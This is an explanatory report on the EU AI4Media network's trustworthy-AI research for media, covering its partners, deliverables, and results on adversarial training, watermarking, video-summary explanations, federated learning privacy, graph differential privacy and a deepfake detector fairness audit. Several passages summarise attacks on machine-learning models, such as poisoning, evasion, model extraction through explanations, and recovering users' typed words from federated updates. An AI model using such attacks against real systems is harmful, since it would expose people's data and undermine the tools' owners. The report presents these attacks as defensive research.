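# AI4Media's research on trustworthy AI for the media sector

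## The network, its partners and its trustworthy AI programme

AI4Media was a European research network that studied artificial intelligence for the media, meaning software that recommends programmes, searches archives, checks whether a video is genuine and flags abusive posts. It ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024 with funding from Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme at the time. Its funding line, ICT-48-2020, aimed to build a "vibrant European network of AI excellence centres" and also funded sister networks such as TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and ELISE. The Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH) in Thessaloniki, Greece, coordinated the project.

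CORDIS, the European Commission's public database of research projects, lists 30 partners: 9 universities, 9 research centres and 12 industrial partners. The industrial partners include technology companies such as IBM and broadcasters such as Germany's Deutsche Welle. A looser circle of associate members grew from 35 organisations at the start of the project to 110 at the end (Bravo and Carola, 2024, *Final report on dissemination and communication activities*).

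The partners planned to try out their research in seven use cases, each a media application with one or more demonstrators meant to help bring the research into practical use. They covered disinformation, news production, video production and archives, social science research on media, video games, music composition, and the organisation and moderation of video collections. By the end of the project, the partners had built and evaluated 11 demonstrators, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, the project's official final account.

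### Why media organisations need trustworthy AI

A broadcaster that adopts an AI model also takes on its failures. DW Innovation, Deutsche Welle's innovation team, asks in *AI in Media Tools* how staff can know that an AI component is reliable and whether they can trust its result enough to use it in their work.

The difficulty in recommendation is mostly about data. Regional stations in a broadcasting association could train a better recommender together than any could alone, but the training data records what individual people watch, and the law may forbid stations from sharing it. AI4Media (2024), in its booklet of highlights on trustworthy AI, describes this situation as a natural use for FLCrypt, a tool for encrypted federated learning, with each station training on its own data and sharing only the resulting model. This use had been proposed but not deployed. Halimi, Holohan and colleagues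 (2024) acknowledge in *Final toolset in robust, explainable, fair, and privacy-preserving AI* that none of the seven use cases dealt directly with federated learning.

Deutsche Welle and the Greek software company ATC worked on a platform where journalists jointly check images, video, audio and text. Such a platform needs a deepfake detector, and CERTH had built one. *Intermediate toolset for robust, explainable, fair, and privacy-preserving AI* (Halimi, Holohan et al., 2023) describes two ways to abuse it. Someone can alter a fake until the detector passes it, or can make the detector label genuine footage as fake, so that a platform removes it or bans the account that posted it. A detector may also fail more often on the faces of some groups than of others, and a journalist who does not know this will trust it in the cases where it is most likely to be wrong.

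Imagga, a Bulgarian image recognition company, led the project's seventh use case, which covered moderation. Futurium, a European Commission website, describes a demonstration in which the system sorts video archives and moderates content in real time, and a journalist uses it to find people, symbols and landmarks for reports on the Second World War and the 2024 Olympics. The war footage shows fairly clearly why the system needs to explain its flags, since a Nazi emblem is historical evidence in a 1940s newsreel but may be grounds for removing a new upload. If an editor can see which part of the image triggered a flag, they can settle the question quickly instead of judging the clip from scratch.

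### Four technical aims and two cross-cutting tasks

Work Package 4 (WP4), officially titled "Explainability, Robustness and Privacy in AI", addressed these problems within AI4Media. IBM's research laboratory in Dublin led it. Four of its six tasks were technical, one each for robustness, explainability, privacy and fairness, which the title omits. The other two applied to all four areas. One analysed the legal and ethical framework for AI in the EU, and the other built a platform for benchmarking, which means comparing AI systems on common data under common rules. The privacy and fairness tasks were due to finish in August 2023, but the partners extended both to the end of the project to allow more research.

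A robust model keeps giving correct answers when somebody is trying to make it give wrong ones. Halimi and colleagues distinguish four kinds of attack, and robustness in their sense covers all of them:

- poisoning, where the attacker plants malicious examples in the training data;
- evasion, where the attacker modifies a legitimate input so that the model misclassifies it;
- extraction, where the attacker reconstructs someone else's model in order to clone it;
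- inference, where the attacker deduces private information about the model or its training data.

Explainability is the ability to show people why a model produced a given output. Deep neural networks are difficult to explain by default. Levacher, a research scientist at IBM in Dublin, notes that even their designers have very limited insight into how these models reach a decision. Levacher adds that users need to understand a prediction whether or not it was right, which makes explainability a separate requirement from accuracy.

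Privacy means limiting what a model reveals about the people in its data. Information can leak during training, when data or model updates are sent between machines, and after release, when outsiders query the model. More data and more detailed data usually improve accuracy, but protecting privacy requires using less of both.

Group fairness requires some statistic, such as the rate of false alarms, to be equal across groups defined by gender, ethnicity or another protected attribute. Individual fairness requires a model to treat similar individuals similarly, whatever their protected attributes. Developers can try to make a model fairer by changing its training data, its training process or its outputs.

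These aims can conflict. Halimi and colleagues warn at the close of the programme that an off-the-shelf privacy measure may make a model less fair, or a fairness measure may weaken its privacy, and that privacy methods such as differential privacy reduce accuracy. They say these trade-offs still need to be explained to journalists and other non-experts.

### Who did the work

Twelve of the 30 partners took part in WP4. The table lists their main contributions; the methods themselves come later.

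| Partner | Main contribution to WP4 |
|---|---|
| IBM Research Europe, Dublin | Leadership of the package; open toolkits for robustness, differential privacy and fairness; work on language models and federated learning |
| Centre for Research and Technology Hellas (CERTH) | The deepfake detector under test; explanations for image classifiers and video summaries |
| Aristotle University of Thessaloniki | Training methods that harden image classifiers; image alterations that protect privacy |
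| French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA) | Control of image generators; synthetic training images |
| Fraunhofer Institute for Digital Media Technology (IDMT) | Encrypted federated learning |
| University of Applied Sciences and Arts Western Switzerland (HES-SO) | Methods that find the concepts a neural network has learned |
| Idiap Research Institute, Martigny | Privacy for models trained on networks of people or items; documentation for a news dataset |
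| KU Leuven | Legal and ethical analysis |
| Université Côte d'Azur | Mathematical study of text explanations; models that reason through human-readable concepts |
| University of Trento | Attacks on and defences for image models; detection of bias in image generators |
| University of Florence | Visual explanations for driving models; detection of unfamiliar images |
| National University of Science and Technology Politehnica Bucharest (formerly University Politehnica of Bucharest) | The benchmarking platform |

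Some of this research relates to the media only indirectly. Florence worked on autonomous driving, and CEA's synthetic images were for training models to count objects. Most entries in the later reports include a passage on relevance to the media, often claiming that a general technique could help a newsroom. This is a reasonable approach for a research network, since a method for explaining image models used in driving may well work on news footage too, but someone still has to test whether it does.

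IBM and CERTH tested the deepfake detector together through the project's exchange scheme for junior researchers. WP4 ran four secondments under this scheme between September 2021 and August 2023. Eight partners contributed to the final toolset report, while Aristotle University and Idiap had finished their contributions the year before.

### The publication record

WP4 submitted seven deliverables, the numbered reports that the Commission requires from an EU project. AI4Media's *Public Reports* page lists their dates. Three are "toolset" reports on the technical research: D4.1 (August 2021), D4.5 (September 2023) and D4.7 (September 2024). Two analyse the legal and ethical framework: D4.3 (February 2022) and D4.4 (October 2023). Two present the benchmarking platform: D4.2 (February 2022) covers the prototype and D4.6 (January 2024) covers the final version. The page's use-case category contains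 no reports, so the technical research is much easier to follow in public than its trials in media applications.

Levacher, Le Borgne and colleagues (2021) wrote the first toolset report, *Initial toolset for robust, explainable, fair and privacy-preserving AI*, and Halimi and colleagues wrote the other two. The reports' own totals appear below, beside the number of entries in each table of contents.

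| Report | Period covered | Entries | Papers published | Open tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D4.1 | September 2020 to August 2021 | 13 | 6 | No total given |
| D4.5 | September 2021 to August 2023 | 25 | 21 | 13 |
| D4.7 | September 2023 to August 2024 | 12 | 12 | 7 |

The entries add up to the "some 50 pieces of work" that Halimi and colleagues claim for the programme. The number of distinct methods is somewhat lower, because two entries are workshops that partners organised and others cover the same continuing work. Fraunhofer's secure federated learning appears in all three reports, and IBM's differential privacy library in two. The entries are spread unevenly across the four aims, with 23 on explainability, 12 on privacy, 9 on robustness and only 6 on fairness. The single fairness entry of the first year was mostly an analysis of what the use cases would need and which existing toolkit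 could supply it.

The counts of 12 papers and 7 tools cover only D4.7. Some of the papers are workshop contributions, which usually face lighter review than main-conference papers, and a few date from 2022 or early 2023, before the period the report covers.

For AI4Media as a whole, CORDIS gives more than 430 publications, more than 110 software releases and more than 45 open datasets. These totals cover every research strand of the project, including new learning methods, media content analysis and the social effects of AI, so they don't measure the trustworthy AI work alone. If no paper appears twice in the toolset reports, WP4's technical tasks produced 39 papers, roughly a tenth of the total. The project's own tallies differ. AI4Media (2024), a closing post from August 2024, counted over 400 publications, nearly 100 tools and more than 40 datasets, while Bravo and Carola found just over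 312 papers, 91 software items and 41 datasets on the website. Late additions may explain part of the gap, but neither source accounts for it.

### How the results came out

Partners published code mainly on GitHub and placed papers and data on Zenodo, a free repository for research outputs. Zenodo records were then synchronised to AI on Demand, the EU's shared catalogue of AI resources. According to CORDIS, AI4Media contributed about 200 assets to AI on Demand and more than 50 models to AI-Builder, a marketplace for models. The project's website had its own library of papers, software and reports.

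Partners differed in how openly they shared their results. Of the ten highlights in AI4Media's trustworthy AI booklet, five link to code, two to a paper, one to a video and one to the benchmarking platform. For the tenth, FLCrypt, users have to request access from Fraunhofer. A media company with staff who can run research code could therefore start trying about half of the tools immediately.

Bravo and Carola report more than 8,000 file downloads from the AI4Media website over the four years. The documents for one of the project's funding competitions account for 2,150 of them, and all public deliverables together for 224. This suggests that few visitors to the site, including media professionals, downloaded the full reports. The figures are weak evidence about scientific readership because they exclude Zenodo, GitHub and the conferences, where researchers would normally look.

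### What still operates

The Virtual Centre of Excellence is, in practice, the project website, which AI4Media relaunched under that name in December 2023. Bravo and Carola set out a plan to keep it online and add material for five years after the project, which would mean until August 2029. The site was still online in May 2025, but news updates were infrequent. The latest month in its news archive was March 2025, and the one before that was September 2024.

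The AI Media Observatory has been more active since the project ended. The project fully launched this curated collection of articles, videos and expert profiles on AI in the media in October 2023. According to the Observatory's *Editorial Page*, KU Leuven's Centre for IT & IP Law took over its leadership in August 2024, with support from the communications company LOBA. Five sponsors now fund it: the Netherlands Institute for Sound & Vision, CERTH's Information Technologies Institute, Imagga, Université Côte d'Azur and CEA. This arrangement was still in place in September 2025, with an editorial board that meets monthly. The board does not accept papers with a purely technical focus, so the Observatory continues the project's work on policy and social impact far more than the research of WP4.

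The technical work went back to the institutions that had done it. AI4Media's code group on Fraunhofer's server was online in December 2025, and its Zenodo collection was online in March 2026. In late 2026, Fraunhofer IDMT still offers trustworthy media technologies to clients on its *Privacy and Trustworthy AI* page, although its 2026 press releases are about health data and the anonymisation of brain recordings.

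*Wrapping Up AI4MEDIA*, a 2025 retrospective by Deutsche Welle's DW Innovation, reports that the project passed its final EU review shortly before Christmas 2024 and that its results continue to be used in other research projects, including AI-CODE and vera.ai. The broadcaster's experimental version of Truly Media, the verification platform at the centre of its use case, was "still unreleased" when the retrospective appeared.

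## Robustness and explainability: methods and results

### Adversarial training and watermarks

Adversarial training is the usual defence against evasion attacks, which alter an input so that a model misclassifies it. At each step, an algorithm alters the training images to raise the model's error as much as possible, within a fixed limit on the size of the changes called the perturbation budget. The model then learns to give the altered images their correct labels. Adversarial training needs far more computing power than ordinary training, so the finished model is more attractive to thieves.

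Model watermarking helps the owner of a model prove that someone stole it. The owner trains the model on a small secret set of images with chosen labels. If someone else's model gives those labels to most of the secret images, it is probably a copy. The owner can check this by querying the model, without seeing inside it. This technique is unrelated to the marks that some companies put on AI-generated pictures.

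Adding ordinary watermarks to an adversarially trained model makes it easier to attack. These watermarks are images unrelated to the model's task, such as pictures of clothes for a model that reads digits. *Elevating Defenses* (Thakkar, Zizzo and Maffeis, 2023), a joint study by IBM and Imperial College London, suggests this happens because memorising unrelated images shifts the model's decision boundaries, the points at which it switches from one label to another. A hundred watermarks have little effect on accuracy on normal images, but attacks exploit small weaknesses of this kind.

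The proposed solution makes the watermarks from the model's own training images, altered as in adversarial training but with a higher limit on how much each image can change. On Fashion-MNIST, a standard set of clothing pictures, the limit was 0.15 for training and 0.3 for the watermarks. Because the watermarks resemble what the model is already learning, they should disturb it less.

The watermarks also have to be different enough that the owner doesn't falsely accuse someone whose model only had adversarial training. An adversarially trained model without watermarks correctly classified 70.95% of altered images at a budget of 0.15, but only 0.43% at 0.3. A model that classifies most of the watermarks correctly at the higher budget was therefore probably trained on them. Thakkar and colleagues checked only one model per dataset, so the rate of false accusations is still unknown.

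| Training method | Fashion-MNIST, normal images | Fashion-MNIST, under attack | Fashion-MNIST, watermarks recognised | MNIST digits, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training alone | 86.91% | 70.95% | none used | 92.82% |
| With ordinary watermarks | 85.42% | 57.75% | 100% | 88.39% |
| With the new watermarks | 86.49% | 65.84% | 93% | 92.01% |

On Fashion-MNIST, ordinary watermarks reduce accuracy under attack by 13.2 points and the new ones reduce it by 5.1, so the new method avoids about three-fifths of the loss. On MNIST, it avoids about four-fifths.

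The new watermarks also survived theft better when an attacker could only query the model and train a copy on its answers. The copies recognised 56% of the new watermarks on Fashion-MNIST and 54% on MNIST, against 8% and 6% of the ordinary ones. The new watermarks therefore only narrowly passed the study's 50% threshold for proving ownership. When the attacker trained the copy further, recognition fell. Thakkar and colleagues say only that it stayed above 45%, so it may have fallen below the threshold. Ordinary watermarks did better in one case, where the attacker had the original Fashion-MNIST model and removed most of its parameters. Recognition of the new watermarks then dropped to about 30%.

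These tests all used small greyscale images and a four-layer network. A broadcaster's models handle colour images and video, and the study gives little reason to expect the same percentages for those models. The study appeared at a 2024 AAAI conference workshop, without a link to code.

The University of Trento worked on robust overfitting, another weakness of adversarial training, in which a model can keep improving on the altered images in its training set while getting worse at resisting attacks on new ones. During training, Trento's method, Self-Residual-Calibration, penalises the difference between the model's scores for the correct label on an original image and on its altered version. Developers can combine it with other remedies for overfitting. The journal *Artificial Intelligence* published the method in 2023.

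### Explaining video summaries

CERTH's work on explanation is the closest to everyday media production. Editors can use a summariser to suggest which parts of a video to keep in a short version, but they still have to check its choices. An explanation of those choices might make checking faster.

CERTH's first method, XAI-SUM, appeared at an IEEE multimedia conference in 2022. Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris (2024), in *An integrated framework for multi-granular explanation of video summarization*, extended it in the journal *Frontiers in Signal Processing*. Their summariser, CA-SUM, gives every frame an importance score, and the three highest-scoring fragments become the summary. One way to explain the result is an adaptation of LIME:

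1. Split the video wherever one shot ends and another begins. If this gives fewer than ten fragments, split the shots further by camera movement.
2. Replace some of the fragments with black frames and run the summariser again.
3. Repeat this 20,000 times with different fragments blacked out, and record the scores each time.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the scores from the pattern of blacked-out fragments. The three fragments with the highest weights are the explanation.

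LIME can be used without knowing how the summariser works. The alternative, taken from XAI-SUM, uses attention weights, which are numbers inside the model that set how much each frame draws on every other frame and on itself. It averages each frame's weight on itself over the fragment. This avoids the thousands of repeated runs that LIME requires, but it works only if the model uses attention and its internals are accessible.

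The framework can also explain a summary object by object. Another model outlines the objects in a fragment and tracks them across frames, so that LIME can black out one object, such as a truck, for the whole fragment. The editor sees the most influential objects in green and the least influential in red. In a video of children playing in leaves, the framework marked a truck green and a house red.

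To test an explanation, the researchers mask a part of the video and see how far the order of the frame scores changes. They measure this with Kendall's tau, a correlation that is +1 if the order stays the same, 0 if the two orders are unrelated and −1 if the order reverses. Three measures follow from it:

- **Discoverability+** is the correlation after masking the parts that the explanation ranks as most influential. Lower is better.
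- **Discoverability−** is the correlation after masking the parts that it ranks as least influential. Higher is better.
- **Sanity violation** is the share of tests in which masking a supposedly influential part fails to change the order more than masking a supposedly unimportant one. Zero is best, and a random ranking would score about 0.5.

In their preprint, Tsigos and colleagues report the following results for the single most influential and single least influential fragments on the two standard video summarisation datasets.

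| Dataset and method | Discoverability+ | Discoverability− | Sanity violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SumMe, attention | 0.568 | 0.971 | 0.063 |
| SumMe, LIME | 0.747 | 0.886 | 0.438 |
| TVSum, attention | 0.579 | 0.983 | 0.000 |
| TVSum, LIME | 0.798 | 0.952 | 0.298 |

Attention scores best on every measure here. SumMe has 25 videos and TVSum has 50, but the scores cover only videos for which the explanation yielded enough top and bottom fragments, and neither version of the paper gives their number. The SumMe scores probably cover 16 videos, since 0.063 and 0.438 match 1 and 7 out of 16, and the TVSum figures fit 47. A stricter comparison, limited to videos with three top and three bottom fragments, seems to rest on 39 TVSum videos and only 5 from SumMe, which makes the SumMe results close to anecdotal.

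There are two more reasons for caution. LIME's regression predicts the scores themselves, while the measures depend only on their order, which may put LIME at a disadvantage. The experiments also used only one summariser, which CERTH had developed itself.

The object-level explanations did much worse. The ranges below cover all the sanity tests, whether the researchers masked one object or several.

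| Fragments in which objects were ranked | Sanity violation, SumMe | Sanity violation, TVSum |
|---|---|---|
| Most influential according to attention | 0.56–0.75 | 0.00–0.28 |
| Most influential according to LIME | 0.60–0.83 | 0.11–0.61 |
| Chosen for the summary | 0.36–0.52 | 0.13–0.34 |

On SumMe, the rankings for the most influential fragments failed more than half the time in every test, which is worse than guessing. The rankings were somewhat better for fragments in the summary itself, and better again on TVSum. An editor who saw a truck highlighted in green and a house in red would have no good reason to trust the colours without knowing how well the method works on that kind of video.

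Tsigos and colleagues' evidence consists of the masking tests and their own reading of the explanations for two videos. They report no trial with video editors, so the claim that explanations would increase editors' trust and make their work easier is plausible but untested.

The code is public on GitHub. The work's AI4Europe catalogue entry, *Explainable Video Summarization*, also links to a web tool that produces summaries for social media. A follow-up, *An Experimental Study on Generating Plausible Textual Explanations for Video Summarization* (2025), adds written descriptions of the influential fragments, generated by the vision-language model LLaVA-OneVision. It leaves out the object-level explanations because LLaVA-OneVision had not been trained on images with masks like theirs.

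### Attention weights as explanations

For text, Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2024) at Université Côte d'Azur came to nearly the opposite view of attention. Their paper, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*, compares attention weights with post-hoc explanations (such as LIME), which analyse a trained model from its inputs and outputs or its gradients. It appeared at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences, and its code is on GitHub.

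They studied a small text classifier that decides, for example, whether a review is positive or negative. It has a single attention layer with several "heads" that work in parallel, and it averages their results. For one head, the score of a text is

score = Σₜ αₜ (W · vₜ)

where αₜ is the attention weight on word t, vₜ is a vector that represents the word, and W is the model's final layer. The review counts as positive if the score is above zero.

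The attention weights αₜ are all positive and add up to 1, so they don't show whether a word counts for or against a positive verdict. That depends on W · vₜ, which can be negative. A word can also have a large attention weight but no effect, if W · vₜ is zero.

In one example, every method marked "questionable" as important, but only LIME and one gradient method showed that it counted against a positive verdict. Only the two attention-based explanations ranked "popular" as the most important word.

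Lopardo and colleagues also worked out what LIME computes for this model. With one head and a long text, its weight for a word is approximately

1.5 × W · (αₜvₜ − α₀v₀)

where α₀ and v₀ belong to the placeholder that LIME puts in the word's position. LIME therefore takes the final layer into account and can give negative weights. It also depends on the placeholder, since a word that the model treats much like the placeholder will seem not to matter.

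This doesn't necessarily contradict CERTH's results. The video tests measure only how much a fragment changes the order of the scores, so an explanation does no worse on them for leaving out minus signs. A newsroom that wanted to know why a model had classified a comment as abusive would need them, because some words may have counted against that label.

The main limitation is that the model has only one layer. It also lacks the skip connections and additional nonlinear steps of practical language models. The proof for LIME assumes a long text in which no word repeats, though in experiments the formula held approximately for texts with repeated words. Lopardo and colleagues also ran some experiments on a multi-layer model, but they have no equivalent theorem for it and warn that approximation errors could build up from layer to layer. The argument about signs seems likely to carry over to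 larger models, since attention weights are positive there as well, but the exact formulas may not.

### Concept discovery

LIME and attention explain one output at a time, whereas HES-SO's method looks for patterns a network has learned across a whole dataset. It records one layer's responses to many images and uses singular value decomposition, a standard matrix technique, to find the main directions in which those responses vary. It then ranks the directions by how strongly they affect the model's prediction and shows the images, and the parts of images, that lie furthest along each one. On Inception V3, an established image classifier, it found zebra coats, the fins of lionfish, the tyres and lettering of police vans, and reflections on bubbles. It also found odd training images, such as a drawing among photographs and a close-up of two ants on wood that looked like a cliff. An archive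 could use this to find mislabelled material. Halimi and colleagues report that people found the concepts easy to understand, but they give no figures. The work appeared at an ICLR conference workshop in 2023, and the code is on GitHub.

### Explanations as a security risk

Explanations reveal information about a model that an outsider can use to build a copy. *AUTOLYCUS* (2023), which IBM contributed to the project, tested this with LIME and SHAP, another widely used explanation method. The paper later appeared in the proceedings of PETS 2024, a privacy conference.

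For a small decision tree that classifies iris flowers, 10 queries with explanations were enough to produce a copy that agreed with the original on every test case. An earlier attack without explanations needed 246 queries. For a decision tree trained on census data about income, 1,000 queries with explanations gave 93.7% agreement. The earlier attack needed 18,323 queries but produced an exact copy, so this comparison is less even.

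The targets were all fairly simple models, including decision trees, logistic regression and random forests. The iris dataset has only 150 flowers, so full agreement is easier to reach on it than on a large media dataset. The results don't show how many queries an attacker would need to copy a deep neural network that moderates video.

The researchers considered two countermeasures: adding noise to the decision boundaries that the explanations reveal, and adding noise to the training data. *AUTOLYCUS* reports that the attack withstood the countermeasures tested. A company that offers explanations to the public should therefore probably limit queries as well, although this would also restrict legitimate users. Halimi and colleagues list no code for the attack.

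### Work with a thin link to media

The University of Florence studied self-driving models that learn by imitating human drivers. These models sometimes stop at a traffic light and fail to move again, because the cars in their training data usually don't accelerate at low speed. Florence's model first decides whether to stop or go, then how to steer and brake. On empty roads in a simulator, this cut the failure rate from 17% to 1% in familiar weather and from 40% to 8% in new weather.

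The explanation work is more interesting for other fields. The researchers took 50 cases in which the car still got stuck at a green light and looked up which training images most resembled the area the model was attending to. In 56% of cases these included a red light, so the model had apparently misread the signal. *IEEE Transactions on Intelligent Vehicles* published the study in 2023. The study's stated use in media is automated cinematography, where a camera would have to move safely around a scene by itself, but the reported tests involved only driving.

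Florence also built a detector for images unlike those in a model's training data, and its code is on GitHub. It scored 92.6 out of 100 at separating familiar from unfamiliar species in wildlife photographs, compared with 57.4 for a standard classifier and 50 for chance. Halimi and colleagues suggest that social media platforms could use it to spot AI-generated pictures. The experiments did not test this use, which is harder because good fakes are designed to resemble real photographs.

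CEA's work on synthetic training images is also filed under explainability, but it improves a model's accuracy and doesn't explain its decisions. The images reduced the average error of one object-counting model from 13.1 to 11.3 objects per image, which would help a media company that needed to count things in pictures. The paper appeared at the computer vision conference WACV in 2024, with public code.

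## Privacy and fairness: methods and results

Extraction attacks such as AUTOLYCUS steal a model. WP4's privacy work dealt with leaks about the people in the training data.

### Federated learning and trust

Regional stations that want a shared recommender but can't pool their viewing records can use federated learning. A central server sends every station the same starting model. Each station trains it on its own records and sends back only the updated parameters, the numbers that the model has learned. The server averages them, usually giving more weight to stations with more data, and sends out the result. The cycle repeats until the model stops improving. This weighting may make the shared model work less well for a small station, whose parameters count for little in the average.

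Federated learning keeps records at the station, but the parameters sent to the server can reveal a good deal about them. In *Re-evaluating the Privacy Benefit of Federated Learning*, IBM's contribution on this subject, Suliman, Leith and Halimi (2023) argue that the method therefore protects people only if they trust whoever runs the server. They suggest that people with that much trust could just as well send the raw data and rely on the operator to delete it straight after training.

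Their evidence comes from Gboard, Google's keyboard app, which uses federated learning to improve its next-word predictions. The researchers simulated users who typed sentences from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. After one small change to the design of the model's final layer, the server could recover every word the users had typed. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that reveals to the server only the sum of many users' updates, gave no extra protection after this change, though it did help with the original design, especially when there were many users.

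Halimi and colleagues also monitored what a Google Pixel 4a phone sent to Google. The messages included data that could identify the device, and so show whether a particular person had taken part in training. Some responses also reached the server without being aggregated. These findings suggest that an operator could weaken the protection without users noticing, but they are not evidence that Google has read anyone's typing.

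The comparison with raw data probably goes a little too far, because it assumes that the operator deletes the data at once. If the operator kept the data, a breach would expose complete viewing records, whereas a federated server would hold only parameters. For the stations, the practical question is who runs the server, and a jointly owned body seems easier to trust than an outside service that trains models for many clients. The study appeared at a workshop of ECML PKDD 2023, a European machine learning conference, and its code is on GitHub.

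### Encrypting the updates

Fraunhofer IDMT's FLCrypt reduces the need for stations to trust the server. It uses homomorphic encryption, which lets the server do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Each station encrypts its parameters, the server averages the encrypted versions, and the stations decrypt the result.

This hides the parameters from the server but not necessarily from the other stations. In a basic set-up, all stations share one key, so a station that intercepted another's update could read it. The finished model may still reveal something about the training data. Fraunhofer planned to add differential privacy to the toolkit, which would limit this.

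Fraunhofer tested FLCrypt on recordings of metal balls rolling down a steel slide, where the model had to tell three surface coatings apart by their sound. Each of the three clients trained on 450 recordings that covered only two of the coatings. Accuracy stayed above 99% with encryption, compared with 100% without it. The task is easy, since the dataset's creators had already reached almost 99% with an ordinary neural network, so it's hard to say how well a recommender would do.

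Encryption raised the time for a complete run from 27 to 48 seconds. The larger cost is in data:

| Model | Parameters | Unencrypted | Encrypted |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLCrypt's test model | 2,745 | 12.6 KB | 4.2 MB |
| MobileNet | 4.3 million | 16 MB | 147 MB |
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 98 MB | 901 MB |
| VGG19 | 143.7 million | 549 MB | 5,051 MB |

Only the first row describes a model that Fraunhofer trained. The others are projections from tests on smaller sets of numbers, in which the growth settled at about 9.2 times. Very small models grow far more, because even a tiny encrypted block is about 0.3 MB. If the stations trained ResNet50 for 20 rounds, as in the test, each would upload about 18 GB, which is feasible over an office connection but probably not from a viewer's phone.

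The project had no use case on federated learning, so it had no obvious place to try FLCrypt on media data. Halimi and colleagues also want more work on side-channel attacks, which exploit indirect information such as timing, before anyone deploys it. The 2024 IEEE International Symposium on the Internet of Sounds accepted the paper. The code is available only on request.

### Differential privacy on networks

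Recommenders can also learn from networks, such as who follows whom. A graph neural network classifies each node in a network (for example, a person or a product) by combining the node's data with its neighbours' data. This helps because friends often like similar programmes, but a model that recommends new friends may reveal who already knows whom.

Idiap's method, *GAP* (2022), limits such leaks with differential privacy. Suppose that G and G′ are two versions of a network that differ in one detail, and M is the training procedure. M is differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs S,

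Pr[M(G) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(G′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is a very small allowance for failure. A low ε means that the output would look almost the same with or without the detail, so an outsider can learn little about it. At ε = 0.1, the detail can make an output at most about 11% more likely, leaving δ aside. At ε = 8, the limit is nearly 3,000 times. The real leak may be much smaller than the limit, but a guarantee at ε = 8 is not worth much on paper.

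GAP can protect either a single link or a whole node with all its links. Protecting a link hides whether Anna follows Ben but doesn't protect Anna's profile, so it is enough only when the profiles are public or harmless. Protecting a node hides whether Anna is in the data at all. This is much harder because one person may have hundreds of links and the parts of the model that learn from profiles also need private training.

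GAP adds its noise at one particular point:

1. A first network condenses each node's own data without looking at the links.
2. GAP adds up the condensed data of each node's neighbours and adds random noise to the total. It can repeat this step to take in neighbours of neighbours, with fresh noise each time.
3. It stores the noisy totals and trains a classifier on them, without consulting the links again.

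An ordinary graph neural network uses the links at every training step, and each use would need more noise to protect privacy. GAP uses them only a few times. New predictions reuse the stored totals, so they cause no further loss of privacy.

Halimi and colleagues plot GAP's accuracy as curves without listing the percentages. On data from Reddit, GAP beat the competing private methods from ε = 0.1 when protecting links and from ε = 1 when protecting nodes. On all three datasets, it did at least as well as a simple model that ignored the links, which is the minimum for such a method to be worth using. GAP would lose some accuracy even without noise, because it fixes the totals before it trains the classifier and so can't learn better ways to combine neighbours' data.

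Whether the privacy guarantee protects a person also depends on the dataset. In the Facebook data, from American students in 2005, each node is a person, but in the Reddit data each node is a post, and two posts are linked if the same user commented on both. Someone who comments often creates many links, so hiding one link or one post doesn't hide that user. A broadcaster would have to check what a node represents in its own data before relying on the guarantee.

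Idiap's successor to GAP, ProGAP, trains the model in stages. Each stage sums what the previous one learned and adds noise once. ProGAP was more accurate than GAP at every ε tested, with a larger advantage in predicting students' year groups than in sorting Reddit posts, where the text alone provides most of the information needed. GAP appeared at USENIX Security 2023, a leading security conference, and its code is on GitHub.

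### The deepfake detector audit

In WP4's most direct test of fairness in a media tool, IBM and CERTH audited MeVer, CERTH's deepfake detector. They ran it on FaceForensics++ and Celeb-DF, two standard collections of real and fake videos that other researchers had already labelled with 47 attributes of the people shown. The main results cover eight of these attributes: race, gender, age, attractiveness, shiny skin, beard, face and accessories. Celeb-DF lacked the labels for race and age.

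The audit used four measures from AI Fairness 360, IBM's open-source fairness toolkit. Each compares a disadvantaged group with an advantaged one:

- Statistical parity difference is the gap in how often the detector labels their videos as fake.
- Disparate impact is the same comparison as a ratio, so 1 is ideal.
- Equal opportunity difference is the gap in how often it catches actual fakes.
- Average odds difference is the average of that gap and the gap in false alarms, meaning genuine videos labelled as fake.

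The team then tried to repair the detector by adjusting its decisions on uncertain videos to minimize the statistical parity difference. The table shows gaps in percentage points before and after the repair. The false-alarm column is calculated from the published measures. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on real videos and on fakes, so guessing would score 50%.

| Comparison | Labelled as fake | Fakes caught | False alarms | Balanced accuracy |
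|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women minus men, FaceForensics++ | −12 → +2 | −8 → +8 | −22 → −16 | 69.5% → 64.8% |
| Women minus men, Celeb-DF | −19 → −9 | −3 → +7 | +5 → +7 | 83.3% → 76.6% |
| Race, FaceForensics++ | +7 → +3 | +10 → +4 | 0 → −2 | 69.5% → 54.7% |
| Age, FaceForensics++ | +15 → −3 | +3 → −2 | +63 → −8 | 69.5% → 54.8% |

On FaceForensics++, the detector missed more fakes of women but raised more false alarms about men. A missed fake can harm a woman whose face was used in it, while a false alarm can harm a man who posted a genuine video, so which group is worse off depends on the situation. The audit always treats a "fake" label as the favourable outcome, which suits only the woman's case.

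The largest gap, about 63 points, is in the false alarm rate between age groups. Halimi and colleagues don't comment on it or say which age group had the higher rate or how many genuine videos the figure is based on. The gap may come from a handful of videos, but a newsroom would want these details before using the tool.

The 19-point gap on Celeb-DF is less worrying than it looks, because it probably arises from a higher share of fakes among the men's videos. The detector caught fakes of men and women at nearly the same rate and had similar false-alarm rates for both. Narrowing the gap increased the differences in missed fakes and false alarms. For race and age, the repair left the detector only a little better than guessing. Each attribute also needed a different decision threshold, so one version of the detector couldn't apply all the repairs at once.

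Heavy make-up roughly doubled the detector's errors, which matters in television, where presenters often wear it.

The team also attacked the detector using only its outputs, which cut its balanced accuracy on Celeb-DF from 81% to 25%. Compressing the images first as a defence raised it only to 50%, because the detector then labelled no video as fake. Its scores still ranked fakes above real videos fairly well, so a lower threshold might have recovered much of the loss. AI4Media says in its booklet that the audit also identified which groups were easier to attack, but it doesn't name them, which is unfortunate because fakes of those people would most easily get past a newsroom. Halimi and colleagues list no separate paper or code for the audit, but the booklet links to a video about it.

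### Bias in image generators

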